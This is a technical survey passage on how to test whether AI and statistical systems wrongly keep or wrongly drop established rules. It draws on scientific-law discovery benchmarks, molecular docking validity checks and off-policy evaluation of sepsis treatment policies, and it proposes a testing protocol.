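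Which system makes fewer mistakes in practice depends on how often the rule is false. If it is false in 5% of real conflicts, A is wrong 13.5% of the time and B 15.3%, but a system that never drops the rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Once the rule is false in more than about 16% of conflicts, B is the best of the three. A is never the best, even if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Testers should report the two rates separately, because a single average depends on how many cases of each kind they collected.

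### Good fits that break the science

Most tests of plausibility cover only the first kind of case. The most thorough is probably SciLaws-Bench, from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has 118 problems in six disciplines, built from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. For each problem, a language model gets real data and up to 30 turns to analyse them in Python, then submits a formula.

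The researchers score the formula's fit and its scientific validity separately. The fit score is based on held-out data, where a formula that ties with the best published one gets 50% and perfect predictions get 100%. The validity score is the share of checks that the formula passes, such as whether it approaches the right limit at high temperature and whether it avoids predicting negative concentrations. A formula that hides a table of memorized data gets zero for validity. A language model applies the checks, and it agreed with the majority of five human experts on 92% of a sample.

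The researchers tested 14 models, including these six:

| Model | Fit | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 56% |

The weakest model scores worst on both fit and validity, but among the others, better fit does little to predict validity. The researchers also compared pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem. In the 9,279 pairs with unequal fit, the better-fitting formula was more valid only 53.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. When the gap in fit was at least 40 percentage points, this rose to 66.4%.

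The 53.6% figure somewhat understates the relationship, because the researchers counted a tie in validity as half an agreement. If 60% of the pairs were ties, for example, the law with the better fit would have been the more valid one in 59% of the remaining pairs, which would still make fit a poor basis for choosing a law.

One problem concerned how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. Capture peaks sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula of all the models. It got 46% of the way from the best published formula to perfect predictions, and would have ranked first if formulas were judged only on held-out data. But the formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that isn't in the data. It passed two of the five checks and also failed the test for hidden data, so its validity score was zero.

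The opposite happened on a problem about the proton's electric charge, where the models had to predict results at higher momentum transfers than any in their data. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit, even though seven of those eight had perfect validity, meaning their formulas obeyed every known rule.

Models also proposed better formulas than they submitted. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 14 points higher for fit than its final answer, while the gap for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 was 3 or 4 points. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the researchers picked the best candidate using the held-out data, which the models couldn't see.

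In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each problem 20 times and then choose among its own answers, five at a time. In 60% of the groups, another candidate was at least as good as the chosen one on both scores and better on one, so the model wasn't simply trading fit for validity. A separate check on the candidates could have improved both, although a stronger model might need it less.

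The validity checks come from published papers, so a correct law that contradicted those papers would lose points. This half of SciLaws-Bench can't detect when a system keeps applying a false rule.

### Molecules that can't exist

Drug designers face a similar gap between score and plausibility in *docking*, which means predicting how a small molecule sits inside a protein. A prediction usually counts as successful if its atoms are typically within 0.2 nanometres of their true positions. A prediction can meet that standard and still have impossible bond lengths, bent rings that should be flat, or atoms that overlap the protein.

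PoseBusters, a set of checks that Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane released in 2023, tests for these errors. On its benchmark, the learned method DiffDock placed 38% of molecules closely enough, but only 12% were both close enough and physically valid. The same checks lowered the success rates of older programs with physical terms in their scores by only a few percentage points.

Later systems improved on this. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed about three-quarters of the molecules closely enough, though 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, meaning atoms were arranged as a mirror image of the correct structure. In 2025, Boltz-1x added physical penalties that steer each structure away from such errors during generation. PoseBusters is now more useful as a minimum standard than for ranking the best systems, because developers can design for its checks.

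Its rules are unusually reliable, but they have exceptions. Some drugs form a chemical bond with their protein, which brings the two molecules' atoms closer together than the rule against overlaps allows. Those drugs would make good test cases for the other mistake.

### Worlds where the familiar law is false

To test whether a system will give up a false rule, researchers need cases where they know the rule is false. They usually use a counterfactual test, in which a simulator follows an altered law.

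*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs every altered law with the original. It uses 20 classic laws and 24 relationships from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models are unlikely to have memorized. The altered version might have a different exponent or an extra interaction between two inputs. Both versions have the same inputs, units and instructions, and the researchers confirmed that neither law predicts the other's results accurately enough to pass.

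In the easier task, the model gets a formula that blends the two laws and has to work out which one applies. The table shows how often all of a model's predictions fell within the permitted error for the classic laws.

| Model | Original law, no observations | Altered law, no observations | Original law, four observations | Altered law, four observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
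| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 2% | 95% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 83% | 0% | 87% | 40% |

Choosing the familiar law without any observations is reasonable, so the zeros in the second column aren't a fault. The last two columns test whether a model follows the evidence. GPT-6 Astra did so in both worlds, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus did much worse when the evidence contradicted the familiar law. The altered formulas may have been harder to work with, but these models only had to choose between two formulas they already had.

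In the harder task, the model has to find the law without being given any candidates. With four observations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of the classic laws and 20% of the altered ones. Much of this gap is probably due to a lack of information, because four observations can confirm a law that the model already suspects but rarely determine an unfamiliar one. When GPT-6 Astra could run unlimited experiments, its success rate on the altered laws rose to 95%.

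Zhao and colleagues emphasize a stricter measure, which also requires the exact formula. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra's score falls from 95% to 1.7%, or one run in 60. They suggest that familiar knowledge may keep models from applying altered laws, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest a different problem. A model that still used the original law would have failed the prediction test, so GPT-6 Astra was clearly no longer using it. It mostly failed to turn accurate predictions into the right equation, and the researchers note that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead.

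The simulators in SciGame add no measurement noise beyond rounding, which makes the task easier than real research. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds 5% noise. It also cites an earlier test, NewtonBench, on which a small amount of noise halved the models' performance. The 22 simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* have features such as gravity that fades unusually fast, invisible particles, and forces that periodically reverse. A model releases test particles, watches how they move, then submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if the prediction error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

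| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 4.5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Newer models would probably do better, but the difference in how the top two worked may persist. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, even as its prediction error kept falling. Claude Opus 4.7 continued to improve its explanations up to the limit of 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 settled on a type of law early and then only adjusted its parameters. In a two-sided test, a model that did this would keep adjusting a false rule instead of rejecting it.

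In the altered half of SciLaws-Bench, models run experiments on a simulator that follows a new variant of a published formula. GPT-6 recovered the complete variant in 42% of the problems. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models recovered the published formula, but none found what the researchers had added. The variants still had to satisfy the scientific constraints for each problem, so they test whether a model can go beyond a known formula, but not whether it will give up a basic constraint.

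### Noticing that something is wrong

The instructions in DiscoverPhysics warn the model that the laws of physics may differ from ours, but a user who asks for a drug dose gives no such warning. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore left the warning out and told the models only to explore a simulated room and report what they learned. The models could push, throw and hold balls and boxes, and build their own instruments. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics.

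A discovery counted only if the report described the altered law correctly and its experiments supported all of its conclusions. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs. The other 11 models made none.

| Model | Correct law | Supported conclusions | Both | Rejected reports on the ordinary room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
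| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 3 |

Including an ordinary room lets the test catch both kinds of mistake. Across all models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this room for inventing an altered law or explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. For instance, DeepSeek-Flash decided that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it.

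GPT-5.6 Luna had no rejected reports on the ordinary room and no discoveries in the others, so it resembles the system that never drops a rule. But one ordinary room isn't enough to measure caution. A model with no rejections in three runs could still have a true rejection rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). With no rejections in 100 runs, the upper limit would be 3%.

Some models observed the anomaly but didn't investigate it. In one room, a red ball began to move by itself after a pause. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test to investigate, and discovered that pushing any object paused a steady force on the red ball. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar movement but continued with its plan. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because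 GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40.

A system can also guard against its own expectations by accepting only patterns that pass a statistical test. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, tried this with 800 wildlife observations. They reversed five well-known patterns in the data. For example, they moved 70% of the fungus sightings into spring, although fungi usually fruit in autumn, and removed the seasonal migration of birds. A language model proposed patterns and wrote code to test them. The system accepted a pattern only if the effect was large enough and statistically significant in both the training data and held-out data.

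Many of the proposals still came from the model's background knowledge of ecology. The tests rejected those that the altered data didn't support, and the accepted findings followed the reversed patterns. Background knowledge can therefore be a source of proposals without determining which ones are accepted.

Following the data can also be a mistake. A faulty import that shifted the dates of the fungus sightings could have produced the same table, and the system would have reported a spring peak that doesn't exist. The held-out data would contain the same fault. A full test would include both real reversals and ones caused by corrupted records, with a clue that distinguishes them, such as photographs dated April that show autumn leaves beside the fungi.

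### Testing a treatment policy without treating anybody

Researchers can't create a hospital where the laws of medicine are different, so they test treatment policies on written scenarios and past records.

A *hazard scenario* describes a situation and a decision that would be dangerous in it, like the four sepsis hazards for the AI Clinician. The tester gives the policy many versions of the situation and counts the dangerous decisions. A policy that never gives a high dose of anything can pass this test, so each scenario needs to be paired with a second one in which the unusual decision is correct. For the rule against maximum vasopressor doses at high blood pressure, the second scenario could be a patient with bleeding around the brain. If the policy's records don't include such bleeding, it can't distinguish the two patients, and testing it on both scenarios will show this.

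*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends varying the scenarios widely, including their outcome definitions, patient mix, available resources and assumptions about unrecorded causes. The reported results should include the range of conditions in which the policy remains acceptable.

Scenarios show what a policy does, but not how many patients would survive under it. To estimate survival, researchers use *off-policy evaluation*, which predicts the results of one policy from records of another. Suppose doctors gave 90 of 100 similar patients a standard dose and the other 10 a high dose. In the standard-dose group, 72 patients survived, and in the high-dose group, 9 did. A new policy would give each dose to half the patients.

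*Importance sampling* weights each patient by the new policy's probability of choosing that patient's treatment, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for the standard dose and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the high dose. The estimated survival rate is (72 × 0.56 + 9 × 5) / 100 = 85%. If one more patient on the high dose had died, the estimate would be 80%.

The problem grows when treatment involves several decisions, because the weights multiply. If a policy gives the high dose five times in a row and doctors chose it 10% of the time at each decision, independently of their earlier choices, only one patient in 100,000 received the same treatment throughout. That patient gets a weight of 100,000.

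If no doctor ever gave the high dose, the records can't support any estimate of its effect, but software may still return one. Suppose all 100 patients got the standard dose and 80 survived. Each has a weight of 0.5, so the formula gives a survival rate of 40%, as if everybody on the high dose would die. A common variant rescales the weights to average 1 and gives 80%, as if the high dose worked as well as the standard one. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

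Another method fits a model that predicts the outcome of every treatment, but its predictions for treatments nobody gave depend entirely on the model's assumptions. *Doubly robust* estimators combine such a model with importance sampling and can correct errors in either one, but they can't supply missing records. Zhao advises researchers to report several estimators and the effective sample size, and warns that estimators can agree because they share assumptions. For example, confounding by something missing from the records can bias all of them.

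### Reporting a range instead of a score

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much the handling of rare treatments matters in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator based on hospital records. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. For 87% of the combinations of state and treatment, doctors gave the treatment too rarely for the developers to estimate its effect. By default, the simulator gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones in the same state. Users can instead set rare treatments to result in the patient's death.

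With the default setting, a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2%. With the other setting, the random policy's survival rate is 0.8%.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting both a lower and an upper limit on survival. Assuming that patients given a rare treatment die gives a lower limit that holds whatever those treatments really do. The default gives an upper limit if rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. Without that assumption, the upper limit is the lower limit plus the probability that the policy uses at least one rare treatment, since all patients given one might survive.

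| Policy | Lower limit | Upper limit, no hidden benefit | Upper limit, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, common treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Given the simulator's other estimates, one policy is certain to beat another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. By this standard, the restricted version of Q-learning beats the doctors if we assume that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, no policy in the comparison is certain to beat the doctors, or even the random policy.

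Alif and colleagues then compared many pairs of policies in which at least one used rare treatments. They could rank 46.3% of the pairs with the assumption and 6.6% without it. Half of the rankings that needed the assumption would fail if rare treatments had just 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

These ranges address both kinds of mistake. A benchmark that assumes new treatments lead to death rejects them all, including good ones, while one that assumes average results can approve a dangerous treatment. But the ranges don't account for ordinary estimation errors. When the researchers used another sepsis simulator and knew its true dynamics, none of 152,237 rankings was wrong. When they estimated the dynamics from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, about one in ten was wrong.

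### A protocol for a new system

A team can start testing its own system before it has any data by running a *prior predictive check*. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, and asks whether the results look possible. In the clearance example, the prior had a mean of 50 L/h and a standard deviation of 20. Of 1,000 simulated drugs, about 6 would have a negative clearance, which is impossible, so a prior that allows only positive values would be better.

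Priors that sound cautious can be much worse. Suppose the analyst gives the logarithm of clearance a standard deviation of 5, to avoid assuming too much. About one in six simulated drugs would then have a clearance above 7,400 L/h, roughly 25 times the rate at which the heart pumps blood.

The same check can detect a system that is too strict. About 23 of the 1,000 drugs simulated from the original prior exceed 90 L/h, but none do with a hard ceiling at 90.

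The next step is to build matched cases, some where the rule is true and some where it is false, and to vary the strength of the evidence. The table shows how often three of the earlier treatments would put clearance above 90 L/h when the true value is 60 and when it is 120.

| Standard error | Likelihood alone (true value 60 / 120) | Normal prior (60 / 120) | Hard ceiling (60 / 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
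| 40 | 23% / 77% | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |
| 20 | 7% / 93% | 0% / 31% | 0% / 0% |
| 10 | 0.1% / 99.9% | 0% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| 5 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

A test that used only the noisiest data would show almost no difference between the prior and the ceiling. The point at which a system changes its answer also shows how much weight it gives the rule, so the team can compare that with the weight a specialist thinks the rule should have.

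If the system includes a language model, the team should repeat the cases with neutral variable names and with swapped names, as Zou and Liu did for priors. The names should influence the answer when the data are weak, because they are the main source of background knowledge, but swapping them should change very little when the data are strong. The team can also measure memory directly by giving the model only the names, units and descriptions of the variables and asking for the standard formula. When Huang and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the best published formula in 44% of the problems and GPT-6 in 34%, so success on those problems may be partly recall.

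To find out which constraints matter, the team should remove them one at a time and record both error rates. The drug-model search by Richardson and colleagues removed the whole abnormality penalty at once, so it couldn't show which part of the penalty mattered. Removing single constraints can mislead too, because two constraints may block the same errors. Suppose a system accepts 5 wrong answers in 100 with limits on both clearance and volume, 6 if either limit is missing, and 25 if both are. Testing each limit separately would suggest that neither is needed. The team should therefore test the system with no constraints as well. If removing a constraint leaves the number of wrongly accepted answers unchanged but lets the system find more true exceptions, the constraint is making the system worse overall.

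Finally, the team should score the explanation separately from the choice, because averaging the two scores would hide a failure in either one. A system can reach the right answer for a bad reason, as Claude Opus 5 did when it identified altered laws that its experiments didn't establish. It can also explain well but predict badly. On the altered versions of recent laws in SciGame, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.82 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but its predictions were accurate enough in only 5.6% of runs.

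The system should explain which rule its answer breaks, what evidence supports breaking it, and what result would change the conclusion. A language model can grade many such explanations, but it shouldn't grade its own, as GPT-6 Astra did in SciGame. Specialists should check a sample that includes both kinds of case, without knowing which system wrote each explanation or what grade it received.
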